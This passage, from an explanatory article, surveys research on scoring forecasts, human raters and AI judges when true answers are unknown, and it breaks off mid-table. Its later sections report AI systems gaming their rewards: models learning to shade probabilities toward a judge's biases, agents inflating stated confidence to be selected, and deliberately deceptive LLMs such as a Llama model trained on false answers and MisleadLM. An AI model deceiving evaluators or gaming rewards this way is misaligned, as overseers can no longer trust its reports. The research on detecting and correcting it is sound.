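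| Questions on which peers copy | Estimated e1 | Estimated e0 | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |

When the peers always copy, the evaluator concludes that they make no errors and applies no correction. A forecaster who has seen the source does even better by repeating it.

The method also assumes that the error rates are the same on every question. If they aren't, a model may score better by misreporting its beliefs, even when the evaluator knows the average rates exactly. Suppose the judge makes no errors on half of the questions and has e1 = 0.4 and e0 = 0.2 on the other half, so the averages are still 0.2 and 0.1. A model that can't tell the two halves apart should still report honestly. If it can tell them apart and assigns a probability of 0.9, it does best by reporting 1 on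 the questions where the judge makes no errors and 0.66 on the others. Training could teach a language model to do this, because the difference between the halves affects its rewards.

This also limits how far surrogate scoring solves the crowd's problem with well-informed forecasters. Surrogate scoring rewards the earlier forecaster, who correctly said 0.8 when the crowd said 0.5, if the crowd's mistakes are unpredictable from one question to the next. But if the forecaster knows that the crowd will say 0.5 on this question, and the crowd's usual error rates are 0.2 each, the rescaled grade will average (0.5 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.5, so the forecaster again does best by predicting the crowd's answer.

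### Tests on 14 forecasting datasets

Real forecasters share news sources and find some questions harder than others, so the assumptions never hold exactly. Liu and colleagues checked how much this matters on 14 datasets with known answers. Four came from the Good Judgment Project and three from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which both asked about world events. The other seven came from MIT researchers, who asked students and colleagues about subjects such as state capitals and the prices of artworks. The datasets averaged from 18 to about 1,300 forecasts per question.

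Liu and colleagues calculated each person's surrogate score without using the answers, then compared it with the true score. The relationship was close to a straight line through zero, with a slope of 0.74 for the Brier rule and 0.73 for the logarithmic rule, where perfect recovery would give 1. Overall, the surrogate losses were about 20% too low, which made forecasters look better than they were. Shared errors would have this effect, because a forecaster who makes the same mistake as the grader gets credit for it. Liu and colleagues suggest multiplying the scores by a constant such as 1.25, which doesn't change the incentives, but they needed the answers to calculate that constant.

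The scores were more reliable for comparing people. Their correlation with true scores exceeded 0.8 on nine of the 14 datasets, more than for any of the four other peer-prediction mechanisms tested. Of the 10% of forecasters with the best surrogate Brier scores, 40% were also in the top 10% by true score, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The advantage shrank when Liu and colleagues kept only four or five forecasts per question. Distance from the extremized mean, the proxy that Witkowski and colleagues used, then had correlations above 0.8 on more datasets than surrogate scoring did. It doesn't require estimating error rates, so it is less affected when there are few forecasts.

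In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) asked whether such scores can improve a crowd's forecasts. They used the same three sources and the same five mechanisms, three of which reward people for the correlation between their answers and a peer's. For each mechanism, they ranked the forecasters and averaged only the forecasts of the top 10% on each question, or of the top ten forecasters if that was more.

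Wang and colleagues use a Brier loss that is twice the usual one, so their figures are halved here. Across the 14 datasets, the average loss was 0.145 for the plain average of everyone's forecasts and between 0.110 and 0.115 for the selected groups. The group selected by surrogate scores did significantly better than the plain average on eight datasets and significantly worse on one. Himmelstein and colleagues had found no such gain from selecting people by proxy score, so the benefit is not guaranteed. The gain was also small in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, where Wang and colleagues had fewer forecasts from each person.

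The five mechanisms did not differ significantly. All five tended to select the same people, so an evaluator who only wants to find good forecasters has little reason to prefer the most elaborate score. The case for surrogate scoring is stronger when the size of the score matters, as it does for payments and training rewards.

Wang and colleagues also tested a statistical method that infers the answers from the pattern of reports. It was almost perfect on two of the MIT datasets but worse than always answering 0.5 on four others, where the majority was right on fewer than 70% of questions. Scoring the forecasters and then averaging the forecasts of the best ones was less precise at its best but much safer. Wang and colleagues still warn against relying on these scores when forecasters discuss the questions beforehand or are machine predictors with similar training.

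### Monthly prizes in Replication Markets

Replication Markets used surrogate scores to award prizes. It was part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to estimate how likely published findings in the social and behavioural sciences were to hold up. The programme covered about 3,000 papers but planned only about 100 replications with newly collected data and 150 with existing datasets. The results would take a year.

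Replication Markets ran monthly rounds in which people answered surveys about scientific claims for a week, then traded in prediction markets on them for two weeks. The markets could pay out only on claims that someone tried to replicate. For the surveys, the team divided the claims into batches, calculated everyone's surrogate score on each batch and gave prizes to the top performers straight away.

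The team reported that participation rose after it began awarding prizes, and pointed to winners who mentioned the prizes on social media. It had no comparison group, and any monthly prize might have had the same effect. Survey forecasts weighted by surrogate score correlated strongly with the market prices. That is weak evidence of accuracy, because the surveys and markets drew on the same pool of participants, who could make the same mistakes in both. The team acknowledged that without replication results it could not say whether it had found the real experts.

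### Correcting AI judges

Developers now routinely use language models to grade other models' answers, and report the share that the judge accepts as though it were the true accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct this figure with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true accuracy = (share accepted − e0) / (1 − e0 − e1)

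This is the rescaled grade from the Brier correction, averaged over many answers. Lee and colleagues estimate the error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also graded. The share of correct answers can differ between the calibration set and the test set, provided the judge's error rates are the same on both.

In a test on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer, GPT-4.1-mini served as the judge. The correction reduced the error in the average win-rate estimate for all six models tested. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were between 0.18 and 0.27 wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality. Running the judge on more answers narrows the intervals only up to a point, because uncertainty about the error rates remains. If a judge has e1 = 0.1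 and e0 = 0.3 and accepts 30% of answers, an interval narrower than 0.1 requires about 200 human grades, even with unlimited AI grades.

The evaluator could instead use those 200 human grades to estimate the accuracy directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when each approach is more precise. For a judge that makes both kinds of error equally often, the corrected AI grades can be more precise only if each error rate is below about 15%. At 10%, they are more precise when the true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges the researchers tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the corrected grades to be more precise, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

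Calibration would take much less work if an evaluator could measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can fail badly. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with 1 − e0 − e1 equal to 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

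| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with error rates shared across models more than doubled the mistake in the estimated gap between them and put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Using separate rates for each model avoided this, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the human grades of each model's answers and gives the AI judge less weight the worse it is. It put the right model ahead but exaggerated the lead.

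Fiedler recommends reporting 1 − e0 − e1 separately for each model and distrusting a shared correction if the values differ. But a shared correction can mislead even when the values are similar. On mathematics questions, the differences between the two models' values were small enough to be due to chance, and the models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. Shared correction still put Qwen significantly ahead, by 5.7 points with one judge and 8.9 with another.

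The same correction can be used in a training reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) applies it to an automatic checker that marks math answers right or wrong. Training still worked well when the assumed error rates were too low, but got worse as the assumed rates rose above the true ones and the division magnified the noise. An alternative that uses only e1 and reweights each example instead of dividing was much less sensitive to a wrong estimate.

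Training a model also changes the answers that its judge grades. Suppose the model learns to write convincing wrong answers, and the judge's e0 rises from 0.1 to 0.3 while the evaluator keeps using the old rates of e1 = 0.2 and e0 = 0.1. For an answer that the model gives zero probability of being correct, the best report rises from 0 to (0.3 − 0.1)/0.7, or about 0.29. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to keep measuring the error rates on the model's latest answers.

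## Human raters of AI answers: payment for agreement and spot checks

Correcting a score for a grader's error rates is easiest when those rates stay fixed. A person's error rate depends on how carefully they work, which depends partly on how they are paid. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate in *Spot Check Equivalence* that Meta spent more than $25 million on human preference data for its Llama 2 model. They warn that without proper incentives, raters may not make the effort to tell true answers from ones that only sound authoritative.

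Suppose a developer hires raters to judge whether an AI's answers are correct. The AI answers correctly 80% of the time, and a rater who checks carefully gives the right verdict 90% of the time. The developer doesn't know which answers are correct, so it pays raters when their verdicts match each other.

When raters are paid for agreement, two who always say "correct" without reading the answers earn more than two careful raters, because they agree on 100% of answers rather than 82%. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that this is a bigger problem for paid judging than for product reviews. Reviewers have already formed an opinion by using the product, but raters form one only because it is their job.

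### Subtracting agreement across questions

Dasgupta and Ghosh's fix requires each rater to judge several answers. Two raters gain a point if they give the same verdict on one answer. They lose a point if one rater's verdict on a second answer matches the other's verdict on a third.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example. One rater judges answers A and B, and another judges B, C and D. Both say "correct" on B, which earns a point. The developer then compares the first rater's judgment of A with the second rater's judgment of either C or D, chosen at random, and deducts a point if they match. The first rater said "wrong" on A, and the second said "wrong" on C and "correct" on D, so the expected deduction is half a point and the expected score is 0.5. If both raters had said "correct" every time, the deduction would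 have been a full point and the score zero.

With the developer's raters, the expected scores are:

| What the two raters do | Agreement on the same answer | Agreement across different answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both check carefully | 82% | 62% | 0.20 |
| Both check half the answers and say "correct" on the rest | 82% | 77% | 0.05 |
| One checks, the other always says "correct" | 74% | 74% | 0 |
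| Both always say "correct" | 100% | 100% | 0 |

For yes-or-no questions, Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. Raters who do the work and then reverse every verdict would earn the same, but they would save no effort. If there is any chance that a trusted rater also judges each answer, honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium.

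Raters must not know which answers the developer will use for the deduction. If they did, they could deliberately disagree on those answers, agree on the others, and earn a full point every time. The developer can prevent this by choosing those answers at random after the raters have finished.

Grades on a scale cause a further difficulty, because a rater who gives an essay 2 out of 5 can expect another rater to give it 1, 2 or 3, and both can gain by treating neighbouring grades as one. The simple repair is safe only if one rater's grade makes the other rater less likely than usual to give any different grade. Shnayder and colleagues tested this condition on 325,523 assessments that students on online courses had made of each other's work. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Their own version, correlated agreement, counts two grades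 as a match if they occur together more often than by chance. Under this rule, no strategy pays raters more than honest grading, and ignoring the answers always pays less.

The incentive also weakens as the AI improves. If a share b of the answers is correct and careful raters have the error rates e0 and e1, their expected score is

2b(1 − b)(1 − e0 − e1)²

The raters' incentive to check is 0.20 when 80% of the answers are correct, but only 0.025 when 98% are. To keep the incentive the same, the developer would have to multiply the payments by about eight, which would also increase the random variation in raters' pay.

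### The trick-or-treat experiment

These proofs show that honesty can be the best-paid equilibrium, but people still have to find it. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether they do with 1,988 online workers, using a generalized form of the original peer-prediction method. Players imagined visiting one of two types of house, which gave out M&M's either 20% or 70% of the time and gummy bears otherwise. Each player privately received one sweet and reported its kind to a clown, who paid players according to how their reports compared. The same three or four players repeated this for 20 or 30 rounds.

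The researchers tried four payment schemes. The first two compared each report with one other player's, and the last two with all three others'.

| Scheme | Expected pay if all are honest | Pay if all give the same report | Games that ended with everyone giving the same report | Games that ended honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | about 46% on "M&M's" | about 5% |
| 2 | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on "gummy bears" | under 4% |
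| 3 | $0.90 | $0.80 | not an equilibrium | none |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

Under the first scheme, only 8% of games began with everyone saying "M&M's". The third and fourth schemes discouraged blind agreement, but they didn't make players honest. More than half of the players in the third scheme used a strategy close to random reporting.

Another 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round. Two thirds of them told the truth throughout, although they had no financial reason to.

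Flat pay may still not work for raters of AI answers. The players could see their sweet without effort, whereas a rater has to read a long proof to find the mistake in it. The researchers suggest that peer prediction may suit tasks where honesty takes much more effort than strategic behaviour. They didn't test the multi-question repair, which depends on making blind agreement pay less than honesty. In the fourth scheme, blind agreement did pay less, but this was not enough to produce honest reports.

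### Cheap signals

Raters can judge an answer by something easy to see, such as its length or style, instead of either evaluating it carefully or ignoring it. Researchers call such a feature a "cheap signal." Dasgupta and Ghosh's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because they assume that a rater who makes no effort does no better than a coin toss and has nothing else to coordinate on.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, describe students grading essays. Half of the essays are good, half are well written and half are long. Graders who read for quality reach the right verdict 70% of the time. They can judge the writing with 90% accuracy and the length perfectly. Under the multi-question repair, two graders would earn the following:

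| What both graders judge | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Quality | 0.08 |
| Writing | 0.32 |
| Length | 0.50 |

Under the repair, graders therefore earn more than six times as much for judging length as for judging quality. This is because the repair removes only agreement unrelated to the particular essay, and agreement about length depends on the essay.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that no scheme based only on reports can rule this out unless its designer knows the statistical pattern of the signals in advance. In their proof, raters could honestly report either of two signals under the scheme, and both signals follow the same pattern. The scheme pays the same for both because payment depends only on the reports. If one signal takes effort to obtain and the other takes no effort, every rater prefers the second.

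Kong and Schoenebeck's solution is to ask careful graders for both their own judgement and their prediction of what a superficial reader would say. This assumes that people who have done the work know how others would answer without doing it. For example, an expert who knows that Maine is the US state closest to Africa can also guess that most people will say Florida. The scheme can then reward what the expert's answer adds to the superficial one.

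### Raters who copy a chatbot

A rater can get a verdict with little effort by pasting the question into a chatbot and copying the result. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which up to 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used language models to cheat on a summarizing task. Software that detects AI-written text is little help when the rater's whole answer is "correct" or "wrong".

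Zhang and colleagues adapt correlated agreement by having the developer obtain the cheap signal too:

1. A chatbot judges the same answers as the raters.
2. The developer groups the answers by the chatbot's verdict.
3. Raters gain credit for agreeing on the same answer and lose it for agreeing across different answers in the same group.
4. The developer averages the groups' scores, weighted by how common each verdict is.

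If two raters copy this chatbot, they always say "correct" in one group and "wrong" in the other. Within each group, their verdicts match as often on different answers as on the same one, so their score is zero. Careful raters still earn something because the chatbot's mistakes leave both correct and wrong answers in each group.

The table returns to the developer's raters and assumes that its chatbot is right 80% of the time.

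| What the two raters do | Score without grouping | Score with grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Both check carefully | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Both copy the developer's chatbot | 0.44 | 0 |
| Both copy another chatbot, which matches the developer's on 90% of answers | 0.46 | 0.18 |

In the last row, copying still pays better than checking, because the two raters share verdicts that the developer's chatbot doesn't predict. The method protects against every form of cheating only under two strong assumptions. Once the developer knows its own chatbot's verdict, the verdicts of the raters' chatbots must add almost no information about the truth, and almost none about each other. Zhang and colleagues tested five language models and found that both assumptions generally failed, and that even separate runs of the same model remained correlated.

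A weaker assumption held when the developer and the cheaters used the same model. After grouping, two human raters were more strongly correlated with each other than with the chatbot, and more strongly than two runs of the chatbot were with each other. This assumption is enough to protect against raters who copy or guess on some questions, but not against raters who do the work and then blend their verdicts with the chatbot's.

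For their main test, Zhang and colleagues took real labels for 3,459 social media comments and 10,461 pairs of AI answers. They replaced some raters with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, guessed at random or mostly gave the most common label. Each kind made up between 0 and 20% of the raters. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen original rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

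| What raters judged | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | With grouping by GPT-4's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Which AI answer is better | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Grouping made a large difference only for comparisons of AI answers, where it also prevented the worst failures. Correlated agreement scored 0.43 or less in a tenth of the simulations, while the corresponding figure with grouping was 0.77. Having the chatbot label half of the questions was usually enough to beat correlated agreement.

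The test favoured the method because the developer and the cheaters both used GPT-4, and because the labels were matters of opinion, for which human judgement is the standard. On factual questions, the method rewards careful raters less as chatbots improve. If the developer's chatbot were right 99% of the time, two careful raters would earn only 0.012.

### Spot checks with and without payment for agreement

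A developer that can afford some expert verdicts can check a random share of the raters' work, but it still has to decide how to pay for the unchecked answers. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that paying for agreement can require more checks than paying a flat rate, even though it uses more information.

Suppose that a rater considers the effort of judging an answer carefully equivalent to losing 0.05 points, and that half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones are long. The developer scores spot-checked answers with the multi-question repair, using an expert who is always right in place of the second rater. A careful rater expects 0.256 points on a spot-checked answer, and a rater who judges by length expects zero.

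With flat pay for unchecked answers, careful work is worthwhile once the developer checks more than 0.05/0.256, or about 20%, of the answers, whatever the other raters do. With payment for agreement, raters earn 0.50 on each unchecked answer if they all judge by length, but only 0.20 if they all work carefully. The developer would then have to check about 63% of the answers to make careful work the better-paid equilibrium.

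The general theorem covers every peer-prediction scheme the researchers knew of that works without advance knowledge of the signals, although for some schemes it needs an extra condition on the scoring rule. The researchers had used spot checks with flat pay for student grading in a large class over three years and reported that the system worked well.

The result depends on raters coordinating on the low-effort signal. If each rater trusts the others to work carefully, payment for agreement needs no spot checks in this example, because a rater would lose 0.20 points by not checking, which outweighs the effort of checking, valued at 0.05. Xu and colleagues say their analysis refutes, "or at least" qualifies, the claim in the earlier paper's subtitle that peer prediction makes things worse. They ask how much a developer must pay to obtain a given level of effort, and express the answer as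 the share of tasks that would need spot checks to achieve the same effect. They cite simulations in which peer prediction was competitive with checking 20% of tasks, provided that raters were already working fairly hard. But they assume that raters honestly report whatever their effort reveals, which excludes agreement on length or a chatbot's verdict. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's assumption is more realistic for raters who have a chatbot open while they work.

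Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checking as very wasteful at the scale needed. That objection still applies where each check takes an expert a long time, since even 20% of a large dataset is a lot of checks.

### Mixing true outcomes with a proxy

The same choice arises when an AI system reports probabilities. Suppose the developer scores a random share c of its reports against the truth and the rest against a proxy with an expected value of m. Under the Brier rule, the best report q for a system with belief p is a weighted average of p and m, just as it was when a loss combined outcomes with market prices:

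q = cp + (1 − c)m

In the earlier example, the model's belief is 0.9 and its expected average for the judge's verdict is 0.73. If the developer checks 10% of the answers, the best report is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.73, or 0.747. Checking half of them raises it only to 0.815. The developer would have to check 94% to bring the report within 0.01 of the belief.

If the developer discards the proxy and scores only the checked tenth, the best report returns to 0.9. The random error in the average score is then about 3.2 times what it would be if the developer could check everything, so an equally precise average requires ten times as many questions. The developer could instead keep the judge's verdicts, use the checks to estimate the judge's error rates, and correct for them.

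### Audits of AI agents

In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use random checks on teams of competing AI agents. Each agent offers a piece of evidence and states how likely it is to be relevant, and a coordinator uses the two pieces with the highest stated likelihood. An agent that benefits from being chosen has a reason to exaggerate that likelihood.

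A proper score alone doesn't remove this incentive. Exaggerating by d adds only d² to the expected Brier loss, while being chosen brings a fixed benefit. If that benefit is worth 0.01, any agent within 0.1 of the cutoff gains by exaggerating enough to pass it.

The researchers tested six agents, built from two small Qwen3 models and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 200 web searches. When the instructions rewarded agents only for being chosen, stated confidence rose by 0.218 on average, and 95.8% of the agents that could cross the cutoff by exaggerating did so. Adding a Brier score reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

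The mechanism cancels the benefit of being chosen and charges each agent for the value lost when it displaces others. It then checks each agent's evidence with a fixed probability. An agent that is checked receives credit for relevant evidence and a proper score for its confidence, both divided by the probability of a check. With a 10% chance of a check, these payments are ten times as large as they would be if every agent were checked, so their expected value is the same.

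In a version where agents could look up the expected payoff of each possible report, the average gap between report and belief was 0.325 with the Brier score alone and 0.014 with the full mechanism. A simpler scheme that only cancelled the benefit and added a proper score did slightly better, at 0.007. But when some noise was added to the agents' payoff calculations, they made errors that changed the allocation 11.2% of the time under the full mechanism, compared with 18.6% under the simpler scheme.

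With a 10% chance of being checked, agents' payments had 15.4 times the variance they had under full checking in the web-search test, and 30.1 times in a test on database faults. In more than half of the rounds, the coordinator checked none of the six agents. Part of the variance comes from using one minus the Brier loss as the score, because an accurate agent then receives about ten points if checked and none otherwise. For an agent that believes and reports 0.9, this part of the payment has a variance of about 8.0. Charging agents the Brier loss instead gives the same incentive with a variance of about 0.65.

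The guarantee assumes that agents care only about their expected payoff in the current round, don't collude, and can't change their evidence after seeing the rules. The developer must also know exactly how much being chosen is worth to the agents. When the researchers misstated this value by 5%, the full mechanism selected the right agents in the right order only 46.5% of the time, and the simpler scheme did so only about 15% of the time.

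### Checking high claims more often

In Zhou and colleagues' scheme, the chance of a check doesn't depend on what an agent reports. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) reduces the number of checks by concentrating them on high claims. In its main example, students take an exam at home and report their own scores from 0 to 1. Every student wants a high grade, and the teacher can retest only some of them.

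The teacher chooses a cutoff γ. Anyone who reports γ or less receives γ without a retest. Anyone who reports a higher score t receives it, but faces a retest with probability

(t − γ)/(t + ξ)

A student whose retest contradicts their report receives the lowest grade allowed, −ξ. The probability of a retest makes the expected grade from any false claim above the cutoff exactly γ, which the student could have received without lying.

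The cost is that weak students receive more than they deserve. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas give:

| Cutoff γ | Average excess in grades | Share retested if the lowest grade is 0 | Share retested if the lowest grade is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 48% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 15% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 2% | 1% |

Meir and colleagues proved that this trade-off is the best available if honesty must be a student's best strategy whatever others do and the teacher may never give an honest student less than they deserve. But they assumed that a retest reveals a student's exact ability. Checking one answer from an AI system doesn't reveal whether it is right on 70% of questions, as it claims. For such noisy checks, they offer mechanisms based on proper scoring rules but don't claim these are optimal.

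### When reporters can recognize the checks

Random checks work because raters can't tell which answers the developer will check. If a rater could tell which 10% of answers would be checked, they could work carefully on those and say "correct" on the rest. They might then catch 90% of the AI's mistakes in the checked answers but only 9% across all answers.

Many developers hide questions with known answers, called golden questions, among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude that golden questions should have nearly certain answers and look like the other questions. In an experiment on the research platform Prolific, such questions revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell people to select a particular option. Their theory also suggests that using four times as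 many golden questions reduces the loss from imperfect monitoring by only a little more than half, because raters adjust their effort to the test.

The two requirements can conflict. Liu and colleagues note that a comparison of two AI answers usually has no clearly correct label, because people's preferences differ. The few comparisons with near-certain answers may be unusually easy, which would make them easy for raters to recognize.

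A language model in training can learn to answer checked questions differently without deliberately identifying them. If the developer checks only short mathematics problems and uses a proxy to score long research questions, training rewards honest probabilities on the mathematics problems and predictions of the proxy on the research questions. The developer can prevent this by choosing the checks at random from all the questions after the model has answered, but only if someone can find the true answer to any question drawn.

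For some questions nobody can, such as forecasts for 2045 or, in Kong and Schoenebeck's example, a person's experience at a restaurant.

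## Rewarding language models for answers that help predict other models' answers

When nobody can find the true answer, a developer can only compare the answers with each other. Paying raters for agreement works because their verdicts, such as "correct", can match exactly. But two language models may each write 500 words on the same problem and share hardly a sentence, so there are no matches to count. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use another language model to measure how much one answer helps to predict the other, and use that measure as the reward. They want a method that still works when the models being scored are more capable than any trusted judge, because a weak judge that grades answers directly may believe a convincing lie.

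### Source, target and expert

Several models, called participants, answer the same question. The method then pairs them up. In each pair, the source is the participant whose answer earns the reward, and the target is the one whose answer has to be predicted. A third model, the expert, gives the probability of the target's answer twice: once from the question alone, and once after reading the source's answer. The source's reward is

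log P(target's answer given source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

The reward is positive if the source's answer made the target's answer easier to predict and negative if it made the target's answer harder to predict. Each participant serves as both source and target for the others, and its score is its average reward as a source.

As a language model, the expert assigns a probability to each word of the target's answer given the words before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, so the expert doesn't have to write anything. The prompt also contains three earlier questions with both participants' answers, from which the expert can learn how the target tends to write and where it makes mistakes.

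In their conference slides, Qiu and colleagues introduce the method with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The answer is 4, but most people say 3, and the people who wrote the question for the 1982 SAT also got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can guess that others will say 3, while someone who says 3 has no reason to expect others to say 4.

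Suppose that 30% of models answer 4 and 70% answer 3. Models that get it right have something in common, so if one model answers 4, the chance that another does rises to 40%. An expert that knows these figures would produce the following rewards, using natural logarithms:

| What the expert has read | Chance that the target says 4 | Chance that the target says 3 | Reward if the target says 4 | Reward if the target says 3 |
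|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 30% | 70% | – | – |
| Source says 4 | 40% | 60% | +0.29 | −0.15 |
| Source says 3 | 26% | 74% | −0.15 | +0.06 |

A model that has worked out the right answer expects a score of 0.023 for saying 4 and -0.026 for saying 3, even though it thinks the target will probably say 3. Rewarding agreement with the target would have pushed it toward 3. The expert translates the source's answer into a forecast, as the central office does in the original peer-prediction method, and the source does best by giving the answer that produces the right forecast.

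### What the theorems guarantee

In the theory, each participant has a private "personal answer", and everyone has the same prior beliefs about how likely each combination of personal answers is. A participant can report its personal answer unchanged or first change it according to some rule. According to Qiu and colleagues' first theorem, which extends an earlier result for three agents, honest answers from the participants and honest probabilities from the experts form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff.

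The first part follows from the logarithmic rule. After an honest answer, the expert's forecast of the target matches what the source believes about it, and no other forecast has a better expected score. The second part holds because the expected reward for honesty equals the mutual information between the two answers, a standard measure of how much one reveals about the other. A participant that learns nothing new cannot raise this quantity by altering its answer.

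The theorem allows ties. As in a self-resolving market, an equilibrium in which everyone swaps "yes" and "no" pays as well as honesty.

A more serious limitation is that the personal answer has to represent everything a participant knows. A language model might know that the answer is 4 and also that the other three participants will answer 3 on this question. With the forecasts in the table, the model that answers 4 averages −0.15 while each of the others averages −0.01, so the wrong answer scores higher. If training repeats such questions, the model can learn to give the popular answer. It could avoid the penalty by writing that the answer is 4 but most models will answer 3, if the expert can use that remark.

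As in reciprocal scoring, evidence that only one participant has is also a problem. A participant gets no reward for revealing a fact that doesn't help the expert predict anyone else's answer. Qiu and colleagues propose using a large and varied group, so that no model can be sure it is the only one that knows. They propose the same remedy for collusion, but in their slides they describe both fixes as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

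The second theorem drops the shared prior, which models trained on different data won't have. It assumes instead that the priors of participants and experts are independent draws from one distribution, and that the method averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium. With probability at least 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε by lying, provided that the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

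(16(I + L)/ε) × log((I + L)/ε + A/δ)

Here A is the number of possible answers, I limits how strongly any prior links two participants' answers, and L limits how much the priors can disagree about the probability of an answer. The idea is that a lie tailored to one expert's beliefs is unlikely to work on a large and varied panel.

This requires large numbers of participants and experts. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options and nobody gives any option less than a 1% chance. I and L could then each be as high as 4.6. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 7,500 participants and as many experts. A gain of 0.1 is already more than four times the honest reward in the puzzle. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so much smaller groups may work. But the theorem gives little assurance for the set-up in the training test, which had four participants and one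 expert.

### Training a deceptive model to tell the truth

For that test, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and general knowledge. The questions had known answers, which the researchers kept out of the scoring and used only to measure accuracy afterwards. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 false answers to make it deceptive.

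The researchers produced the corrective data by having four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer each question, with one copy instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about a sixtieth of the participants' size. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question, which gave 120,000 pairs. They then trained the deceptive model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

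This restored most of the accuracy that the deceptive training had removed. As a baseline, the researchers had an AI judge grade each answer from 1 to 10 and built the pairs from those grades. Peer prediction with the 135-million-parameter expert worked better than the judge, whether the judge was the same small model or Mistral-7B, which is about 50 times larger.

It is impressive that such a weak model could supply a useful training signal, but three of the four participants were honest, so the scores only had to pick out the one that differed. The honest answers came from the model's original version, so training mostly had to restore its earlier behavior. When the researchers applied the same training to an ordinary Llama model, its accuracy hardly changed. They also calculated all the scores before training began, so the model could not try new kinds of lies and keep the ones that scored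 well, as it could in reinforcement learning.

### Weak experts and strong participants

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. The participants in each experiment were copies of one model with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters. Some were told to answer honestly and others to give false but extremely convincing answers. The experts ranged from 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

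The AI judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction, by contrast, became better at detecting deception as the size gap widened, including at gaps of more than 100 times. It also improved with more participants and more experts. The same trend appeared when the participants came from three different model families, and with MisleadLM, a model that had become deceptive through ordinary training on human feedback rather than instructions. A peer prediction evaluation took 20–80 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 10–30 for the judge.

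Their explanation compares the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, so a witness adds little. A less capable juror has to rely on the witness, so honest testimony helps much more and false testimony does much more damage. The formula supports only the claim about honest testimony. If the expert already gives the target's answer a probability of 0.95, even a perfect source can earn only 0.05. If the expert starts at 0.5, the source can earn 0.69.

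The detailed results don't fit the explanation neatly. The next table shows the percentage of questions on which a model's honest copy scored higher than its deceptive copy, where 50% would be chance.

| Expert | Participants: Qwen2.5-7B | Participants: Qwen2.5-3B | Participants: Qwen2.5-0.5B |
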